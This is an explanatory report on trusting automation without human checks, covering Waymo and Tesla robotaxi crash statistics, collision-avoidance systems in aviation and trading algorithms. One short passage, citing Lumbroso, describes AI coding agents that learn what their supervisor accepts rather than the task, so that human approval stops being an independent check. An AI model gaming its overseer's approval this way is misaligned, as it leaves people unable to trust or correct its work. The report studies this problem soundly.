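# When should automated decisions in aviation, driving and finance be trusted without a human check?

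## What does it mean to trust an automated decision without a human check?

An automated decision is a choice that a machine makes and carries out by following its programming. Aircraft have landed themselves for decades, trading programs have long sent orders to exchanges, and some taxis now run with nobody at the wheel. In all three fields, some decisions take effect before any person has looked at them.

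A driverless taxi waits to turn left across oncoming traffic. Its software uses sensor data to estimate the speed of each approaching vehicle, chooses a gap and turns the wheels. The driver's seat is empty, and nobody in a control room approves the choice.

When an airliner lands in fog that hides the runway from the pilots, the autopilot follows radio beams that mark the centreline and the angle of descent, then raises the nose for touchdown at roughly fifty feet. The pilots chose this kind of approach and watch the instruments, ready to abandon the landing, but they do not approve the moment when the autopilot raises the nose.

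A market-making algorithm continuously offers both to buy and to sell a security and earns the difference between the two prices. When a price moves on another exchange, the algorithm sends a new order in well under a thousandth of a second. Staff at the firm set the algorithm's limits in the morning and see its position later.

### Human checks and system verification

The pilots can still stop the landing, and the trading staff can switch the program off, though by then it may have sent thousands of orders. A human check, in the strict sense, means that a person independently verifies an individual automated decision before it takes effect or in time to reverse it. The person may approve the decision beforehand, as when a large order waits until a trader confirms it, or monitor the system with the power to override it, as the pilots do in the fog. A person can also review a decision after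 it takes effect if somebody can still undo it. For example, bank staff may examine a suspicious payment while the money can still be recovered. Later review cannot serve as a check on a taxi's turn, because nobody can undo a collision. An investigator who studies the crash a month later may help make future cars safer, but has not checked the decision to turn.

The common phrase "human in the loop" is too vague to capture these distinctions. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition, that human input enters the process "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. They suggest more useful questions, such as whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction first. If the person is slow, distracted or absent, a trading order that needs approval waits, while one that proceeds unless vetoed goes to the market. Waiting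 is not always safe, since an aircraft at fifty feet cannot pause until someone responds. Much therefore depends on whether there is a safe fallback, meaning a low-risk action available when a decision is in doubt, such as a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away), a stop at the roadside or a halt in trading.

System verification is the testing, analysis, certification and audit of a system as a whole. When an aviation authority certifies an automatic landing system, its engineers accept evidence, rather than approving each landing, that landings with this equipment will go right often enough within set limits of wind and visibility. Such limits are the system's operating conditions: the places, weather, speeds, markets or tasks for which someone has approved or tested it. An automatic cap on order size is neither a human check nor system verification, because it inspects every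 order without a person taking part.

A check is independent when its information and its likely errors do not come from the system being checked. Suppose a system errs once in 1,000 decisions and an independent reviewer misses one error in ten. One wrong decision in 10,000 then gets through. If the system and reviewer instead rely on the same faulty sensor, and the reviewer therefore misses nine errors in ten, nine wrong decisions in 10,000 get through, even though the reviewer and the procedure have not changed. The same problem arises when a pilot's display uses the same bad height reading as the autopilot, or when a risk manager judges a trade using the pricing model that proposed it.

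A reviewer's check is also not independent when the only evidence is the machine's own account of its decision. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes AI coding assistants that ask a person to approve a command when the person can't realistically assess its consequences in the time available. A reviewer who understands nothing can satisfy that procedure. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. The taxi, for example, might record that it turned because the gap was seven seconds and would have waited at five. An engineer could then test that claim by replaying the scene with a shorter gap, rather than simply approving the decision. Lumbroso acknowledges that his cases are illustrations from his own work, so the proposal remains unproven.

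### Trust and trustworthiness

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) write that trust "supplants supervision" when direct observation becomes impractical. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust and reliance don't always occur together, since an operator may trust a system and still work by hand because there is no time to engage it.

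People can trust an automated system too much or too little. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground because its crew didn't intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned. Distrust, which falls short of what the system can do, leads to disuse, as in paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. Trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Lee and See add that trust should also be specific. It can vary with the function (one autopilot mode rather than the whole aircraft) and with the moment, because a system that works well in still air may work badly in a crosswind.

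Some researchers sort the grounds for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is the automation's track record. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is whether people are using it as its designers intended. Regulators look for much the same things when they ask for test results, a design analysis and a statement of operating conditions.

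Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, and it doesn't make the system any better. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust and trustworthiness separately. An AI model is trustworthy with respect to a contract, meaning a stated expectation of how it will behave, if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it will keep the contract and accept the risk that it may not. Under these definitions, "Can we trust driverless cars?" can't be answered until someone names the contract, such as turning across traffic without a collision on a given set of streets in dry weather.

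They consider trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring how far people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. If trust doesn't change, something else was producing it. Their example is a polished interface. A passenger who trusts the taxi because its screen displays the surrounding traffic beautifully would trust it just as much if the driving system were worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the taxi drives well. Because trust can match trustworthiness by luck, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust.

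For an institution considering removing a human check, trust in an automated system is warranted when its reliance on the system matches what the evidence shows the system can do under stated conditions. The institution needs that evidence even if its reliance happens to match the system's abilities. Public enthusiasm and public fear are not evidence of this kind.

### How much of the task the machine performs

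People usually describe automation in road vehicles with a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines the levels by what the driver and the system each do.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Nothing sustained; at most it warns or brakes momentarily | Drives |
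| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects |
| 3 | Conditional | Performs the whole driving task within its operating conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | High | Performs the whole task and its own fallback within its operating conditions | Need not be there |
| 5 | Full | Does the same wherever a person could drive | Need not be there |

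The level numbers describe roles and are not safety grades. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level depends on which feature is engaged, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next.

Drivers must monitor the car continuously at Level 2 but not at Level 3, and carmakers have found it expensive to move from one to the other. *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (S&P Global, 2026) reports that the manufacturer bears liability from Level 3 upwards, and that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's revised 7 Series. Hands-free Level 2 systems, which keep the driver responsible, are spreading faster. Robotaxi firms have gone beyond Level 3. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) places the taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company,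 at Level 4 and treats Level 5 as still very hard to reach.

Level 4 cars may still have remote human support. The 2021 edition of the scale added terms for it, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), and in August 2026 AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, published guidance on training remote assistants. These assistants advise a car when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. This is seldom a human check in the strict sense, because if the software asks for help only when it detects difficulty, the assistant never sees the mistakes it makes without detecting any.

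A level assigned to a whole vehicle doesn't show which parts of a decision are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A collision warning automates the first two and leaves the rest to the driver, while the taxi performs all four. An airliner's flight director calculates and displays steering commands, and the pilot moves the controls. In trading, a person may decide to buy a million shares while an algorithm splits the purchase into thousands of small orders.

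Separating these four functions exposes a weakness in many approval steps. A person may have the formal power to choose the action, but the check is hardly independent if machines gather and interpret everything that person sees. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning question whether levels-of-automation frameworks predict how people perform in complex work, and describe a "crisis of confidence" in them. Their objection applies to using the scheme as a guide to design, not to the more modest use of the four functions to locate the point at which a person could still notice that something is wrong.

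### Fixed rules and learned systems

Most of the evidence from aviation concerns fixed-rule automation, in which engineers write the logic themselves. For example, they might program a system to raise the aircraft's nose when the measured height falls below a set value. Engineers can list the requirements for such a system, trace each one to the code that fulfils it, and test the code at its limits.

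MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, notes that cockpit alerts cover only the failures that designers identified, and gives the DC-9 airliner as an example. Its logic suppressed the wind-shear warning for seven seconds while the flaps were moving. On 2 July 1994, an aircraft met severe wind shear at 275 feet near Charlotte while its flaps were moving, and crashed. Anyone could have read the rule in the design, but to see the danger they would have had to imagine wind shear arriving in those seven seconds.

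Learned systems have no such rule to read. Developers fit a model's parameters to examples, such as images of cyclists or histories of prices, and this fitting produces the model's behaviour. No line of code specifies how much room to leave a cyclist. Jacovi and colleagues describe a medical classifier that performs strongly on samples resembling its training data and poorly where some features were infrequent, a difference that an overall accuracy score would hide. Process, one of the grounds for trust that Lee and See list, is much harder to inspect in learned systems, so trust has to depend more on performance.

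According to Jacovi and colleagues, a test supports trust if the data represent the situations to come, if those situations do not shift much over time, and if the measure stands for the contract in question. Each condition can fail. Miles driven in dry sunshine are weak evidence of how a car will handle snow. A trading model tested on calm years may later face a market panic. A low count of interventions by safety drivers may mean that the drivers were inattentive. Earlier test results may also no longer apply after retraining, which can change behaviour well away from the fault that the developers meant to fix.

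The problem is wider still for AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that plan a series of steps and carry them out with software tools. Their range of possible actions is open-ended, so testers cannot list it in advance. Lumbroso raises a further difficulty that older autopilots do not pose. An agent that has learned what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task", so the supervisor's approval is no longer an independent sign of good work.

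Many products combine learned models with hand-written rules. A car may use a learned model to recognise pedestrians and hand-written limits to control its speed. A trading firm may use a learned model to forecast prices and a hard block to automatically stop any order outside set limits. Each part needs its own evidence. Decades of automatic landings are good grounds for trusting that technology, but not for trusting a neural network in city traffic.

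### The dispute

Those who would drop the human check argue that once a machine outperforms people, a person who can overrule it mainly adds errors and delay. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combining people with AI lowered performance where the AI was the better judge and raised it where it was not. People also watch a reliable machine less closely (automation complacency) and tend to follow its wrong advice (automation bias). Defenders of the check answer that a good average, such as a low crash rate for driverless cars, comes mostly from ordinary situations and cannot show safety in rare ones, and that a decision nobody checked may leave nobody answerable for it. For accountability, though, an ineffective check may be worse than none. Green, whom Wilson and colleagues also cite, argues that rules requiring human oversight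 let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then escape responsibility for the harm. Two people can accept the same crash statistics and still disagree about the check, because they may differ on whether the person notices anything the machine misses and how well testing covers rare cases.

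## Do driverless cars crash less often than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often than human drivers on the city streets where they run. Researchers inside and outside the company have reached that result by different methods. Nobody has a comparable result for any other robotaxi company, mainly because the others publish little or no mileage data.

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, and the crashes are harder to count. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of their automated cars. Until June 2025 its order covered any physical contact, so the database includes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. People seldom call the police about a scrape, and they fail to report many worse crashes too. Comparing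 a crash rate based on the raw company reports with one based on police statistics therefore makes automated cars look worse than they are.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, dealt with this problem by reading the reports one at a time. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, and merging them left 977 incidents. The researchers dropped about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or no real crash had occurred (for example, a parking-gate arm came down on the car). This left 736 crashes from all companies.

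Three researchers used the narrative in each report to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable. If somebody complained of pain but then left the scene, they judged a police report unlikely. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until all three did. Their answers were yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They counted every maybe as reportable, which raises the driverless cars' crash count.

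Waymo cars with no human driver had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Both rates exclude freeways, where Waymo did not yet run cars without a driver.

| City | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
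|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is based on only two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's crash rate would have been 48% below the human rate there, and with one more, it would have been 55% above, so the result is not evidence that Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers.

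The judgement about which crashes to count matters far more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the final sample, and counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But for Waymo's rate to match the human rate, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 crashes they coded as not reportable, or 45%. As a check, they looked at whether the federal data mentioned police involvement, and found it in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of those coded as maybe reportable and 16% of those coded as not reportable. If the 16% holds for Waymo's driverless cars and all those crashes should have been counted, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

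Waymo's cars also crash in different ways. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance. Crashes in which anyone was hurt were 81% less frequent. Collisions with cyclists were the only type with a higher rate than among human drivers, apart from categories too vague to interpret, but there were only three, and the uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times higher.

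A second independent preprint, Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), compared the mix of crash types in the federal reports from every company with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes, without using mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on how Jang made the comparison. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. A mix of crash types can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less overall, and the finding on turns depends partly on how well a language model classified the crash narratives, but the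 results are consistent with the mileage studies.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a much larger and more recent record on its safety website, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. Waymo compares three main kinds of crash with a human benchmark, excluding minor damage.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
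|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Austin is no longer an exception, as Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark after 21 million miles there, and 90% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. Across all five cities, it reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. The improvement is smallest for crashes that are often caused by another driver's mistake. Waymo reports 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes with an injury, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

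The serious-injury figure needs more caution than the other two. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The company counts a crash in this category only after obtaining a police report that confirms the severity, and classes it as "unknown" until then. Ten more confirmed cases would cut the reduction from 95% to 78%. Waymo's cars also haven't driven enough miles yet for a statistical comparison of deaths alone.

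The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, and divides the crashes into eleven types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven types was significantly more frequent. The figures through June 2026 use the same methods, but peer reviewers have not examined each later update.

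### How researchers build the human benchmark

Estimating the crash rate for human drivers involves as many choices as estimating the rate for driverless cars. Some of these choices substantially change the comparison, as the injury figures from the two main sources show.

| City | Waymo, from Teoh and colleagues | Humans, from Teoh and colleagues | Waymo, from its own site | Humans, from Waymo's site |
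|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 3.25 |

(Injury crashes per million miles; the first two columns cover 2021 to 2024.)

Waymo's site reports a higher injury rate for the company's cars than the IIHS study does, because Waymo counts any alleged injury, including those that nobody would have reported to the police. To make the human rate comparable, Waymo adjusts it for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so there are about 100 crashes for every 68 reported, and Waymo multiplies the police figure by about 1.47. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, this correction is about as large as the whole gap between the two sources' human rates. But NHTSA's estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may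 differ between cities. If San Franciscans report more of their crashes than other Americans, the correction makes human drivers there look more dangerous than they are. Waymo doesn't correct the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are in those comparisons.

In San Francisco, the human crash rate on Waymo's site is more than five times the one in the IIHS study. Underreporting explains little of this difference, and most of it probably comes from geography. The IIHS study, by Teoh and colleagues, covered the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars at the time kept roughly to the city itself. Dense streets produce more crashes per mile, so a regional average understates how often humans crash where Waymo drives. Waymo starts from county data and gives more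 weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This adjustment is sensible, but it is large, and the company being judged designed it. Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat it.

Waymo's choice of benchmark doesn't always favour the company. The IIHS figures give Waymo a larger advantage over human drivers on injury crashes than Waymo's own site does in Phoenix (81% against 71%) and Los Angeles (77% against 65%), but a smaller one in San Francisco (76% against 90%). Even without Waymo's benchmark, its San Francisco injury rate of 0.67 is 47% below the IIHS human rate of 1.27. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, since it counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-reported ones for human drivers.

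Road type can also bias the comparison. Both sources leave freeways out of the human crash rate, because people have fewer crashes per mile there and including them would make a taxi that never uses freeways look worse. The remaining streets may still differ. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. If Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets, they will have milder crashes for that reason alone. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for people, which suggests that the taxis may drive more at night, when the risk is higher. Neither source could adjust for speed limit or time of day, because nobody has the human mileage broken down that way.

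Researchers count each driverless car that crashes, so they have to compare that rate with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, not the number of crashes. Police statistics often list crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022, human drivers in the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure can make a driverless fleet look nearly twice as dangerous by comparison. Both main sources use the second.

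Empty cars may make driverless cars look safer in injury comparisons, but they can't explain why driverless cars crash less often. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody aboard. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injury. Waymo reasonably replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that these deployments have fallen by 95%.

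### What the critics say

Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the researchers discarded most of the driverless crashes and then compared 89 crashes with more than 24 million human ones. The complaint about size is mistaken, because when one group is far larger than the other, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Adding another billion human miles would barely change it. From Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, researchers can estimate a reduction of between 60% and 75%, but they can't conclude much about Austin or cyclists. The complaint about discarding crashes is more serious because the result depends on it, but coders would have to have misjudged nearly half the rejected crashes to erase the difference.

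A better objection is that the evidence comes partly from the companies themselves. The IIHS researchers are independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash narratives. Jang found that the wording of narratives can mislead a reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model given the narratives identified this in only seven. Human coders may do better, but they read the same texts. Companies have also left information out of their reports. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, accepted a consent order from NHTSA after it failed to report fully a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

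Insurance claims offer a partial answer, because people other than the cars' operator file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, using mileage data from Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. This was not simply because Waymo's cars were newer, since the reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with human-driven recent models with modern driver assistance.

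Another criticism is that the average driver is a low bar. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than this average doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, drunk drivers included. This is fair if the taxi replaces a typical driver, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to replace a sober professional. No public crash and mileage data is good enough to settle how driverless cars compare with sober professionals.

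All these figures combine years of driving by different versions of the software. Waymo says, correctly, that splitting the figures by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, but a good overall crash rate cannot rule out a fault in a recent release. Waymo relies on tests before each release to catch such faults.

### Tesla and the other companies

The 736 crashes in the IIHS sample included 141 from Cruise and 53 from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Neither company had published the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) attributes this to federal rules that require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo's record does not show how safe a competitor with different sensors and software is.

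Tesla's robotaxis have attracted the most attempts at comparison with human drivers. The service began in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors aboard. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* counts 14 crashes through January 2026, two of them with minor injuries. According to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*, the news site Electrek used Tesla's earnings report to estimate that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla says the average American driver has a minor crash every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often as people.

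This calculation has the reporting problem that the IIHS researchers spent months removing. The same rough method gives Waymo one crash every 98,000 miles, which would make it more than twice as dangerous as a human driver, but the careful studies show that it isn't. Tesla's figure still looks worse than Waymo's, especially since Tesla had people aboard to prevent crashes, but it is based on 14 crashes and an outside estimate of the mileage.

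Outsiders also couldn't tell Tesla's serious crashes from its trivial ones, because the company had NHTSA redact the narratives. The agency released unredacted reports in 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in which a remote operator was driving, one of whom went up a kerb and hit a metal fence. The crash count therefore doesn't measure the automation alone, since it includes crashes by remote operators and leaves out those that safety monitors prevented.

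*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a more recent claim, from the company's July earnings call. "Notable" is Tesla's word and has no fixed meaning in the federal data. Even if it meant police-reportable, as the IIHS researchers used that term, 380,000 miles would be too few to prove much. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, a fleet would average about one and a half crashes over that distance, and would have none about one time in five. By November, the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had crashed eight times in its first two months of service, according to a count relayed in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That count can't be judged without knowing the miles driven and the circumstances of the crashes.

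### Harms that crash counts miss

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. Waymo's taxis have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing to let children on or off. By January 2026 the cars had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, none involving a collision, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the school district, who described a taxi that drove past while a student "was still in the road".

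Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 to keep its taxis from illegally passing school buses, and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles the following month. The violations continued. The school district asked the company to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. On 12 January, a taxi stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly answered no and the taxi drove past. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix. Waymo says it has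 received no citations since March.

Waymo also says that its taxis are better than human drivers around school buses, which may be true. Six vehicles, including the taxi, passed the bus on 12 January, and the company notes that human drivers in the district had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo taxis, and nobody has published how many stopped buses each group meets. A fleet also shares its software, so one error in handling buses can recur in every car and every city until engineers correct it.

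In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless car developers about what he called a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. The letter, quoted in Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Crash statistics would not include a patient's death caused by a taxi delaying an ambulance. Morrison rejected the defence that these are rare edge cases, and dpa-AFX's *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) reports that he gave the companies until the end of the month to propose solutions. NHTSA has not published a rate for these incidents or a comparison with human drivers, who also get in the way of ambulances.

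## Do automated systems make better decisions than pilots?

Crash rates cannot show whether automated systems make better decisions than airline pilots. Large passenger jets all fly with two pilots and extensive automation, so their safety record reflects the combined performance of pilots and automation. Waymo's taxis, by contrast, can be compared with human drivers because they drive separately on the same streets.

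Comparing the safety records of autopilots and human pilots doesn't show which makes better decisions, because they fly in different conditions. Pilots choose when to engage the autopilot, and it disconnects when its sensors disagree or conditions exceed its limits. The autopilot therefore does most of the routine flying, while pilots handle many of the difficult situations. Fatal accidents have become much rarer as cockpits have gained automation, but engines, training, weather forecasting and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so the decline alone doesn't show how much automation contributed.

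Researchers can learn more from narrow functions in which the machine's decision prevails. Some are routine, such as controlling fuel flow and power in a modern engine, which computers do more consistently than a person could, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. No pilot checks each adjustment. Three other functions apply only in emergencies, when seconds matter or there may be nobody able to fly the aircraft.

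### Collision-avoidance commands

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance, height and closing speed. If another aircraft is on course to pass dangerously close, TCAS issues a command, usually to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The command comes roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should respond within about five seconds. On most airliners, TCAS chooses the manoeuvre and the pilots fly it by hand. They have no time to verify the command, and in cloud they may never see the other aircraft.

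On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone while his colleague rested, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the climb command, and another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

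Either plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. German investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS command, but also found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, later made it explicit that pilots must follow the TCAS command even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

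This rule applies even though some TCAS commands prove unnecessary, for example when a climbing aircraft was about to level off safely below the other. An unnecessary manoeuvre usually does little harm, but if one crew disobeys, a coordinated escape can become a collision.

TCAS also can't prevent some collisions, even if pilots always follow its commands. In 2006, a business jet whose transponder wasn't transmitting collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil, and all 154 people on the 737 died. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington at about 300 feet. TCAS suppresses its climb and descent commands below roughly 1,000 feet, so the jet's pilots received only a traffic warning. Neither accident is evidence that pilots should second-guess the commands they do receive.

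### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

A hard turn in a fighter jet can drain enough blood from the pilot's brain to make them pass out. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the jet's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

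The system performs the manoeuvre without anyone's approval, though a conscious pilot can override it. Its designers worried most that it would interfere with deliberate low flying, so they made it wait until the last moment, when a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so. A pilot's failure to pull up by then is, in effect, part of the evidence that the system should intervene.

During a training flight in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and his jet dived. His instructor radioed him to recover, but the jet's automated system pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots. These saves are unusually convincing because it is fairly clear that a diving jet with an unconscious pilot would have crashed. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the crashes the system should have prevented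 but didn't.

Airliners instead have terrain warnings, and the pilots fly the escape manoeuvre. In 2012, the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia mistook a correct warning for a database fault and switched the warning system off. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 45 people aboard. Airlines could not simply copy the fighter system, because an airliner cannot pull up as hard and has to approach the ground on every landing.

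### Emergency autoland

Garmin, an American avionics company, designed its emergency autoland system mainly to fly and land small aircraft if the pilot collapses. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start automatically, for example after a loss of cabin pressure. It selects an airport using information such as runway size, wind and rain, then flies there while avoiding terrain and broadcasting its position. After landing, it brakes and shuts down the engines. Passengers usually can't check its decisions because they don't know how to fly.

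AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that Garmin Autoland was first used in a real flight emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. It broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious.

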